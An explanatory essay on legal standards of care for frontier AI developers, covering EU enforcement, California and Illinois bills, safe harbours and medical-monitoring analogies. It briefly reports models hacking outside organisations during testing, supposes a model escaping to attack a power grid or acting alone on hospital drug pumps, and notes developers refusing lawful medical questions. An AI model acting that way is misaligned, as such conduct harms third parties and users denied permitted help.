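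The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code, supplies much of the missing detail. A company that signs the code must write a safety framework, carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout the model's life. Within five business days of confirming the framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. Under the American state laws, many near misses need not be reported.

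Article 55 applies the phrase "state of the art" to the protocols and tools that developers use to test models. Samwald and colleagues extend it to the framework and to safety measures generally. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

This standard is stricter than ordinary negligence law, which usually allows time for new research to become established practice. A signatory that did not use a cheap and promising training method, such as the one Kutasov and colleagues published, would have to explain the omission much sooner. But Samwald and colleagues accept a company's own method if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently.

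The Code is less demanding about how much risk it allows. Signatories must make sure that systemic risks are "acceptable", but they write and justify the criteria for acceptability themselves. The AI Office can dispute a lenient criterion, but the Act sets no numerical threshold that it could cite.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission describes the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

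CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and suggested that it may shape expectations elsewhere. It could do so through American courts, where a plaintiff suing a developer in California could cite the Code as evidence of what the developer's competitors have agreed to do. If the developer had signed the Code too, she could also ask why it didn't take the same precaution to protect her that it took for European regulators.

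### EU enforcement in December 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these obligations on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Office can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would do little about copies of an open model that people had already downloaded. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

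The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the office turned to the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

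Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. It had not found that either company broke the law.

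The companies have a serious defence because both accidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers systemic risks arising from a model's development as well as its use, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the accidents might count as failures of risk assessment. The Commission's argument is stronger for a model the company had already released in some form than for one it never sold. Both companies signed a Code that covers development before release, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope. If the exemption applies, the EU's duty would not cover the kind of accident that has most alarmed regulators so far, although an injured person could still sue for negligence.

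### California's SB 1047

Before California passed the disclosure law SB 53, its legislators tried to impose a duty of reasonable care through SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

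An earlier version required each developer to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of such harm. Opponents said that nobody could prove a model safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) replies that they misread the bill, which expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators nevertheless replaced the phrase with "reasonable care" in August.

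Assurance depends on how confident the developer can be in the result, and care depends on what it did. Suppose a developer runs every available test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, and the results are ambiguous. It may have tested with reasonable care, but it cannot honestly give reasonable assurance that the model is safe. Brookings thought the amendment probably made safety less rigorous in exchange for a standard with centuries of precedent.

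The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) referred to a developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It also required developers to take reasonable care in testing and in adding safeguards. A separate clause banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. That clause concerned the model's danger rather than the developer's conduct, so a developer that tested carefully but misjudged the result might still have violated it.

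To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered four things:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of developers of comparably powerful models, both in quality and in implementation
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

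The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". Under the second, a developer's failure to follow its own protocol would have carried more weight than a breach of a company's internal manual does in an ordinary negligence suit. The third would have written industry custom into the statute, but with other frontier developers as the comparison group, so a developer could not have defended a weak protocol by citing smaller companies. Because the comparison was not conclusive, a court could still have found the whole industry careless, as Hand did with the tugboats. Developers would also have had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as NIST.

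The attorney general would have enforced the bill. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, that is up to $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, over any violation. This made the final text somewhat stronger than Brookings describes. Brookings says the amended bill let the attorney general sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent, but that limit applied only to the penalties.

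### Anthropic's letter, the critics and the veto

Anthropic had asked for many of the August changes, including the narrower powers to act before harm. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It listed "clarifying the standard of care" among the main benefits. The bill would make clear that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and it would tie their liability to the quality of their safety protocols, giving them a reason to write protocols that worked.

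This was right about the incentive but somewhat overstated the bill's legal effect. The four factors governed the duties in the bill, which only the attorney general could enforce. A victim suing for negligence would have had to persuade a judge to apply the same factors. Many judges might well have done so, since the factors closely resemble the evidence that courts already hear.

Anthropic was less comfortable with anyone applying the standard before an accident. It worried that the attorney general might overuse injunctions, and that auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement, including "reasonable care". An auditor can readily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but juries and judges decide whether those were the right tests, after hearing from both sides. Anthropic preferred to create incentives rather than prescribe precautions while the science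 was at such an early stage, but thought that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Its preference has a drawback, because the power to stop a careless release matters most when the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

Other critics opposed the whole bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that its shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators then limited the requirement to models the developer controls. Developers who released open models could still have faced liability under the duty itself, as Brookings acknowledges, because people can cheaply remove an open model's safeguards and a jury might find the release careless. But ordinary negligence law already creates that risk. Some of the startup investors' objections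 were wrong. The startup funder Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The early draft's perjury clause would have punished only deliberate lies, and legislators later removed it.

The Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and applied stringent standards to even basic functions, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. GZERO Media quotes his warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes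 California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports.

Newsom's first objection applies to the bill's fixed requirements, such as annual audits, which covered every model in the bill's scope. It is a weak objection to the duty of care, because reasonable care already depends on the circumstances, and a model that poses little danger requires few precautions. His objection about smaller models was stronger. A specialised biology model that cost $20 million to train would have fallen outside the bill however dangerous it was, unless someone had made it by modifying a covered model. But that is a reason to cover more models, and SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also covers only very large ones. SB 53 kept the written protocols and incident reports but dropped the enforceable duty of reasonable care.

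### Whether a vague duty gives fair notice

A company should be able to find out beforehand what it could be fined for. American courts treat this as a constitutional requirement and can strike down a penal law that is too vague. In the 1990s, Montana had no numerical speed limit for cars in daytime, only a ban on driving faster than was "reasonable and proper". A policeman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour on a clear road but could not say what speed would have been legal. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), Montana's highest court held that the ban was too vague to enforce.

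A frontier developer could raise much the same objection to a duty to test with reasonable care. It might ask the regulator whether 500 hours of testing are enough and get no answer until it has released the model. The objection is more serious for penalties than for damages, because damages shift a loss that somebody has to bear, while a fine for a harmless misjudgement creates a new loss.

Courts have nevertheless upheld many laws that turn on reasonableness. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), a challenge to the antitrust laws, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that people's fates often depend on whether they judge a matter of degree the same way a jury later does. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate businesses, partly because a business can take legal advice and ask the regulator what it expects. Unlike Stanko, who had to judge his speed alone while driving,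 a frontier developer has months to plan a release, and it usually knows more about the danger than the regulator does.

Guidance and settlements can gradually supply some of the detail that a duty of reasonable care leaves out, as they did for data security. But companies often settle because fighting is expensive, so the terms may reflect what the agency could extract rather than what the law requires. When a complaint lists eight failures, other companies have to guess which of them mattered. The FTC needed more than a decade and dozens of cases to give "reasonable" security a settled meaning. Perhaps 5 to 15 companies fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties, so a comparable body of cases may never develop, or may develop only after the models involved are out of use.

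The small number of companies also helps because a regulator can talk to each of them directly. It can also order a specific precaution first, and fine the developer only if it disobeys. A developer could not object that an order to disconnect a test machine from the internet is vague. The FTC's powers mostly work this way, and British inspectors often begin with a notice. The weakness is that the first careless act goes unpunished, which is tolerable when a customer list leaks but much less so when a model helps someone start an epidemic.

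For dangers that severe, the regulator has to publish detailed requirements before anyone breaches them. The EU's Code does this for procedures such as testing before release and reporting incidents, so a signatory that skipped them could hardly claim to be surprised by a penalty. But the Code lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a developer fined for choosing the wrong level would have a much stronger claim that nobody had warned it.

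## Legal protection for developers that meet an approved standard

A legislature can make a duty of reasonable care more predictable by approving in advance either a standard or a body that writes one, and making developers that meet the standard harder to sue. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. The protection in recent bills and statutes ranges from a small advantage in front of a jury to a near-total bar on suits.

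### Four strengths of protection

In a hypothetical case, a government-approved certifier tests whether a developer's model can help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and certifies it. The certifier does not test whether the model can tamper with hospital equipment. One of the developer's engineers notices that it can and proposes a filter costing $1 million a year, but managers reject the filter because the certificate does not require it. A criminal then uses the model to change the settings of drug pumps across a group of hospitals, seriously injuring 40 patients. The patients sue the developer for negligence.

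Under the weakest protection, compliance with the standard is evidence that the developer took reasonable care, as it usually is already in negligence law. The developer would tell the jury that it passed an expert's tests, and the patients would answer that those tests had nothing to do with drug pumps. The patients would probably win because of the engineer's warning.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the patients show otherwise. This changes little, because plaintiffs in a negligence suit already have to prove carelessness. The presumption matters only if the statute requires unusually strong proof to rebut it, or if jurors give the certificate more weight because the statute recognizes it. The engineer's warning would probably be enough to rebut the presumption.

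With a full defence, the developer wins by proving that it held a valid certificate, even if it was careless. The patients would have to argue that the certificate did not cover hospital equipment, or find an exception in the statute, such as one for reckless conduct.

Immunity bars the claim itself, so a judge can often dismiss the suit at the start, before the developer has to hand over internal documents. The patients might then never learn about the engineer's warning. A full defence that the developer can prove with only a certificate has nearly the same effect in practice.

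The strength of the protection determines whether the developer has a financial reason to buy the filter. Suppose an attack that does $200 million of harm has a 1% chance of happening each year without the filter and a 0.2% chance with it. The filter prevents $1.6 million of expected loss for $1 million, so leaving it out is negligent under the Hand formula. If victims always win, a developer without the filter can expect to pay $2 million a year in damages. If a presumption lets the developer win a quarter of the cases, it can expect to pay $1.5 million, and the filter is still cheaper. Once victims win less than half the time, skipping the filter saves money. With a full defence or immunity, the developer saves the full $1 million and patients bear the extra risk.

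### Dean Ball's proposal

The most detailed plan for a strong safe harbour comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball wrote it as a fellow of Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification of AI. The plan works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the AI industry.
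2. Each body publishes safety and security standards that demand more than ordinary care.
3. A developer that wants certification chooses a body, which audits it once a year.
4. A certified developer is safe from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The body can withdraw that protection if the developer breaks the standards.
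6. The commission audits the bodies and can revoke the licence of a negligent one, which ends the protection of every developer it certified.

The protection does not cover a developer's own accidents. If a model escaped during testing and attacked a power grid, the grid's owner could sue as before. Plaintiffs could also still bring claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

Ball limits the protection to misuse because he thinks AI will become a platform that most other activity depends on, like electricity or the telephone, and people defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person selling the water should be liable for everything the apes do with that intelligence.

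The comparison works well for a model that teaches programming to a future thief, but less well for the drug pumps. Frontier developers test their models for the ability to commit particular crimes and can block some of the requests, while a phone company does no such testing on its network. Ball also points out that many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so his analogy supports the safe harbour only if certification is similarly demanding.

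Ball also objects that, in practice, plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese agent Manus, for example, ran partly on an Anthropic model when it appeared, so Anthropic would have been the easiest target for anyone Manus harmed, however little Anthropic had to do with the harm. Ball also cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. That comparison does little to support his own plan, because the vaccine scheme pays people who give up their suits, while under Ball's plan the injured patients could sue only the criminal, who may have no money.

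The exception for gross negligence might help them. But a jury would then have to decide how far the developer fell below reasonable care by rejecting the engineer's filter, and that decision would be no more predictable than the one Ball wants to take away from juries.

The threat to revoke a certifier's licence is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. If two companies use a lax certifier and one of them causes a disaster, both can lose their protection, so each has a reason to choose a stricter certifier. Ball admits that this penalty is crude. With so few frontier developers, a single certifier might cover half the industry, and a commission would hesitate to expose all of its clients to lawsuits because of one client's accident.

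Ball would accept weaker versions of the safe harbour. It could apply only below some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, developers would have either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. Alternatively, certified developers could have only a presumption of reasonable care in every case, though he expects that some companies would then not bother to join.

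### What happened to SB 813

California legislators considered a similar plan in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that Fathom sponsored. The March 2025 version went further than Ball's paper. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a full defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered accidents as well as misuse, and it would have protected companies that merely used a certified model.

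The committee's analysts gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, since a plaintiff could use what it found to argue that it had acted intentionally.

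The analysts also doubted the certifiers' independence. Applicants would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify and that it was one of them.

Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. Consumer Attorneys of California argued that companies could already tell juries that they had met a good standard, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standard turned out to be inadequate. This argument is persuasive unless juries often hold companies liable even when they met a good standard, as supporters of safe harbours fear.

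In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. The governor signed an even weaker version on September 9, 2026. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. An organisation may charge the companies it assesses, but its fee cannot depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited to an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

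In less than 18 months, the protection in SB 813 therefore went from a full defence to a presumption and then to evidence, which is roughly what ordinary negligence law already offered. The developer in the drug pump case could show the jury its audit, but the patients could still win. The statute may affect the supply of auditors more than it affects liability. Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that auditors have about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

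### Ohio, Texas and Colorado

Three other states have enacted safe harbours that bear on AI or on computer security.

| | Ohio data protection law (2018) | Texas AI law (2025) | Colorado AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Full defence | Presumption of reasonable care | Presumption of reasonable care |
| What a company must do to get it | Run a security programme that follows a recognised framework | Nothing | Follow the act's requirements |
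| Cases it affects | Tort suits over data breaches | Suits by the attorney general | Suits by the attorney general |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Repealed before it took effect |

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* protects a business that loses people's data to hackers if it has a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework or the Center for Internet Security's controls. How extensive the programme must be depends on the business's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools.

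Under Ohio's approach, a business has to prove in court that its programme met the conditions, and no outside body certifies it in advance. One condition is that the programme's design protects against "any anticipated threats". If an AI law had a similar condition, the developer in the drug pump case would probably lose its defence, because its own engineer had anticipated the threat. Ohio's approach therefore deals with untested dangers better than a certificate does, but gives companies less certainty. It would also be hard to copy for frontier AI, since the NIST framework for AI sets no maximum rate of failure.

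The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) presumes that a company used reasonable care whether or not it follows the NIST framework. Under a separate clause, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review is not liable if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This clause gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, whereas the first version of SB 813 discouraged them from looking. Texas also excuses a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way.

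These protections apply only when the attorney general sues under the AI law, so the injured patients could still bring an ordinary negligence suit in Texas. The presumption of reasonable care also makes little difference, because most of the law's prohibitions on private developers require the state to prove that the company intended to do wrong. One, for example, bans building a system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide.

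Colorado's 2024 act required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Companies that followed its detailed requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. On May 14, 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on disclosure. The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, and complying with it provides no defence under other laws (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

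### The Illinois bill on catastrophic harm

Illinois legislators considered much stronger protection in February 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These were incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to have enabled a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

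A developer would have had the shield unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, it had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests and safeguards, and nobody had to approve it. The bill required the developer to follow the protocol before releasing the model but contained nothing about following it afterwards. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by signing up to the EU's code of practice or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill did not require the models to do well in the evaluation.

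SB 3444's threshold would have produced strange results. Suppose the model attacked the drug pumps on its own after a single instruction from the criminal. If 40 patients were seriously injured, all of them could sue the developer for negligence, but if 120 were, none could. Ball's version with a threshold does the opposite, reducing a developer's protection as the harm grows. There is a case for limiting liability for disasters that no company could afford to pay for, but above the threshold SB 3444 would have removed liability for mere carelessness altogether.

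*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil described the approach as "pretty indefensible", and Lior said it would be very hard to prove that a company had acted intentionally when AI was involved.

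In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a report by the newsletter *Transformer* reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said that OpenAI had supported SB 3444 because it would help to harmonise safety rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the shield for approval. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement in April, because the shield was the bill's main provision. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the audit bill, which preserves other legal duties and remedies and which Illinois later enacted. SB 3444 never left committee, and its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22.

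### Whether protection would make AI safer

Supporters of safe harbours reasonably object to relying on juries. Fathom argues that a juror would struggle to decide whether an AI company chose the right tests ten years earlier, when the field was new. By then the technology will have changed so much that other companies could learn little from the verdict about what to do. Experts could instead set standards before anyone gets hurt and keep revising them. Ball adds that one bad ruling could set back the American industry while it competes with China.

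Protection could also make some developers safer. If certification requires precautions that a careless company would otherwise skip, the promise of fewer lawsuits may persuade that company to take them. In the drug pump case, certification might be the only reason the developer tested for biological weapons. The public gains only if these added precautions outweigh the ones that certified companies stop taking, such as the engineer's filter.

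Ball argued about this with a critic named Cullen in the comments on his blog, Hyperdimensional. Ball's posts had emphasised contracts for allocating the risks of AI. Cullen replied that a bystander has no contract with the developer. Cullen argued that if a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and it should be the developer, which was at fault and could have prevented the harm more easily. Ball thought safety advocates were preoccupied with harm to third parties and neglected the risks that ordinary businesses face, though he accepted that contracts cannot deal with catastrophes.

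Cullen's main objection was to treating compliance with industry standards as conclusive proof of reasonable care. Companies under commercial pressure would write the standards, and legislators would commit to honouring them without knowing what they required. Cullen thought a system with public oversight looked "much better". Ball's 2025 proposal includes public oversight, which answers the objection about commercial pressure, but legislators would still be committing to standards they had not seen.

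Ball's best reply was that a wide empirical literature casts serious doubt on whether tort liability makes companies take precautions, and that people assume negligence law will work. Cullen conceded some doubt about liability's effect on rare catastrophes, but still regarded it as one of the better tools for changing behaviour. If Ball is right, removing liability would reduce safety only slightly, but it would be less obvious why developers would accept stricter standards to escape it. Ball could answer that companies dislike unpredictable lawsuits even when the lawsuits do not make them more careful.

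The committee's analysts feared a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which a certified developer has little reason to look for new dangers. AI Frontiers warns of "accountability theatre", where companies produce paperwork instead of making their products safer, and points to a shortage of qualified independent auditors. Competition among certifiers could make this worse. A certifier with only three or four clients depends heavily on each one, so it has a reason to be lenient with a developer that threatens to leave. California's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove that pressure, because a disappointed developer can still hire another certifier the next year.

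Approved standards also go out of date quickly. Ball himself estimates that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, which puts it within reach of many more criminals. An annual audit could miss most of that change. Ohio gives businesses up to a year to adopt a revised security framework. That may be tolerable for protecting customer records, but it is a long time in frontier AI. Moonshot's latest model, for example, was far better at hacking than its predecessor, even after the company filtered the training data.

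A narrower safe harbour would avoid some of these problems by protecting a developer only against claims about dangers that the certifier had recently tested for. A developer that passed a demanding test for attacks on power grids could rely on its certificate if criminals later attacked one, unless it had learned in the meantime that its safeguards were failing. The injured hospital patients could still sue, and the developer would have had a reason to buy the filter. Developers would lose some of the certainty they want, since the parties would argue about exactly which dangers each test had covered.

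## How the standard of care rises or falls over time

Juries' view of reasonable care changes with industry practice, research and statutes. In five years, juries may expect every developer to take a precaution that one developer takes this year. Companies can also abandon a precaution because their rivals have, and the next defendant can then truthfully say that few developers take it.

### How a precaution becomes expected

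The standard of care can rise without a new statute or a new rule from a judge. Suppose a cautious developer starts paying outside hackers to attack its misuse filter before each release, and describes the practice in a public report. A rival's lawyers read the report and recommend copying the practice, because they know that if a victim sues their company, the victim's lawyer will ask why it did not do the same. Once three or four companies have adopted the practice, an expert witness can testify that careful developers hire such hackers, and the remaining companies stand out for not doing so. After one of them loses a case or settles an expensive one, lawyers advise all their clients to adopt the practice, and later juries hear that it is ordinary.

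Safety frameworks have already spread in much this way, though courts have so far played little part. METR introduced the idea in 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. California required large developers to have a framework little more than two years after the first one appeared.

The practice of publishing a framework spread, but no particular level of safety spread with it. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic hoped that openness would promote a "race to the top", but warned that companies could declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It also wanted a harder incentive, such as stronger liability for catastrophes.

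### Gibson's feedback loop

The law professor James Gibson thinks this process, which he calls "doctrinal feedback", can also make people too careful. *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care* (Gibson, 2008) gives the example of a doctor examining a swollen lymph node. She is nearly certain that it is only infected, but she orders an ultrasound in case a jury later disagrees. If enough doctors do the same, the ultrasound becomes customary and therefore part of reasonable care. A doctor who wants a margin of safety must then order a biopsy too.

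The loop occurs only if the legal standard depends on what people actually do and people consistently do more or less than it requires. Gibson compares it to a speed limit that resets each day to the previous day's average speed. The limit gradually falls if drivers stay a little below it because they fear an expensive ticket and don't trust the police radar, and it gradually rises if tickets are rare and drivers are in a hurry.

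An AI developer could face the same pressure. In the first section's invented example, a developer with a misuse filter still faces a 0.2% chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion in harm. It has taken reasonable care and should owe nothing, but suppose a quarter of juries would wrongly find it careless. Its expected damages are then $5 million a year. A second filter costs $2 million and blocks nothing that the first one misses, but it impresses jurors and cuts the share of wrong verdicts to one in twenty. Expected damages fall by $4 million a year, so the company buys the filter. If its rivals do too, jurors come to expect two filters, and the company has a reason to look for a third precaution.

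Gibson does not claim that this happens everywhere. Outside medicine, judges and juries can follow Hand's rule that an industry never sets its own test, so a developer without the second filter could try to prove that the filter was useless. Medicine is more vulnerable because courts defer heavily to doctors' customs. Medicine also has little to restrain costs, since insurance pays for most extra tests and doctors often earn a fee for them.

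Even the evidence of custom can be wrong. In *Helling v. Carey*, nobody disputed the experts' testimony that eye doctors did not routinely test younger patients for glaucoma, but Gibson cites a later study suggesting that a high percentage of them already did.

A frontier developer pays for its own precautions, so it has more reason than a doctor to resist expensive ones. Gibson relies on work by John Calfee and Richard Craswell, who showed that people facing a vague standard take too much care when extra care is cheap and liability is expensive, and too little when carelessness is profitable and they will probably escape liability. On that reasoning, developers are most likely to overuse precautions such as refusing users' requests. Turning away a lawful medical question costs the developer almost nothing, though it may leave the user much worse off. Developers are more likely to delay releases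 too little, because delay is expensive.

### Electronic monitoring in childbirth

Gibson's main example is electronic fetal monitoring, which records a baby's heart rate during labour. Doctors hoped it would help them detect a lack of oxygen in time to prevent brain damage. American hospitals had about 1,000 of the machines in 1972. Four years later 99% of teaching hospitals had one, and by 2002 doctors used them in 85% of births.

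Few people tested fetal heart monitors before buying them. Some doctors thought a trial would be unethical because it would deny the machine to half the mothers. The researcher who ran the first randomised trial, in 1976, mainly wanted figures that would persuade reluctant mothers to accept monitoring, and was surprised to find no benefit. Nearly all the later trials found that the monitors prevented no more deaths or lasting injuries than checking the heartbeat at intervals with a stethoscope, though they did reduce seizures in newborns.

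False alarms led to unnecessary surgery. Gibson cites an estimate that doctors trying to prevent cerebral palsy would perform 2,324 unnecessary operations for every one that might help. But a doctor who believed the research and went back to the stethoscope would have departed from custom in the specialty that patients sued most.

Fear of lawsuits helps explain why the practice survived two decades of discouraging trials, but it was not the only cause. Doctors believed in the machines at first, manufacturers promoted them, and *Life* magazine ran photographs of a healthy baby that one of the machines had supposedly saved.

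### Anaesthesia monitoring in the 1980s

Anaesthesia is the best-known success story from the same period. *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, an article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), reports that people then believed anaesthesia killed between one in 10,000 and one in 4,000 patients. With some 20 million anaesthetics a year in the United States, that meant 2,000 to 5,000 deaths a year. Some patients died because a doctor had put the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe and noticed too late. In 1982 an ABC television documentary told Americans that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia.

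Lawsuits had become very expensive too. Anaesthesiologists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, John Eichhorn recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020). Eichhorn chaired the committee that wrote Harvard's response in 1985, a set of mandatory monitoring standards. The committee expected resistance but met none, according to *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which describes the standards as affordable and achievable in all settings.

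Eichhorn took the still unpublished standards to a new committee of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the profession's national body. The ASA adopted its own version in October 1986. This required qualified staff to stay in the room throughout, which some had not always done. They had to watch the patient's heart trace continuously and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. They also had to use an oxygen analyser and an alarm that sounded if a ventilator became disconnected.

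The ASA at first only "encouraged" doctors to use two newer devices, because not every hospital had them. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which reveals a misplaced breathing tube. The ASA made pulse oximetry part of the standard in 1989 and capnography later.

Both committees deliberately chose the word "standards" instead of "guidelines". Eichhorn explains that a doctor who injured a patient while wilfully ignoring the standards would certainly lose in court. Most anaesthesiologists already did much of what the standards required, so the standards mainly affected the minority who didn't.

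### How much credit the standards deserve

Anaesthesia became safer, but estimates of how much differ widely. Many accounts say deaths fell from one in 10,000 operations to one in 200,000. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* repeats these figures but notes that the underlying study gave no data on statistical significance. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* gives a much smaller improvement, from one in 2,500 to one in 13,000 over 50 years.

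Harvard's own record is encouraging but inconclusive, because it includes too few accidents. Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* reviews a study by Eichhorn that found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in over a million operations between 1976 and 1988. Only one happened after Harvard adopted the standards in mid-1985. At the earlier rate there would have been perhaps three or four, but the difference was not statistically significant.

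Malpractice premiums for Harvard's anaesthesiologists fell by 33% in 1989 alone, and by 66% between 1986 and 1991. Eichhorn regards this as a form of proof, since insurers cut prices for financial reasons. But some insurers were also reducing premiums for doctors in general.

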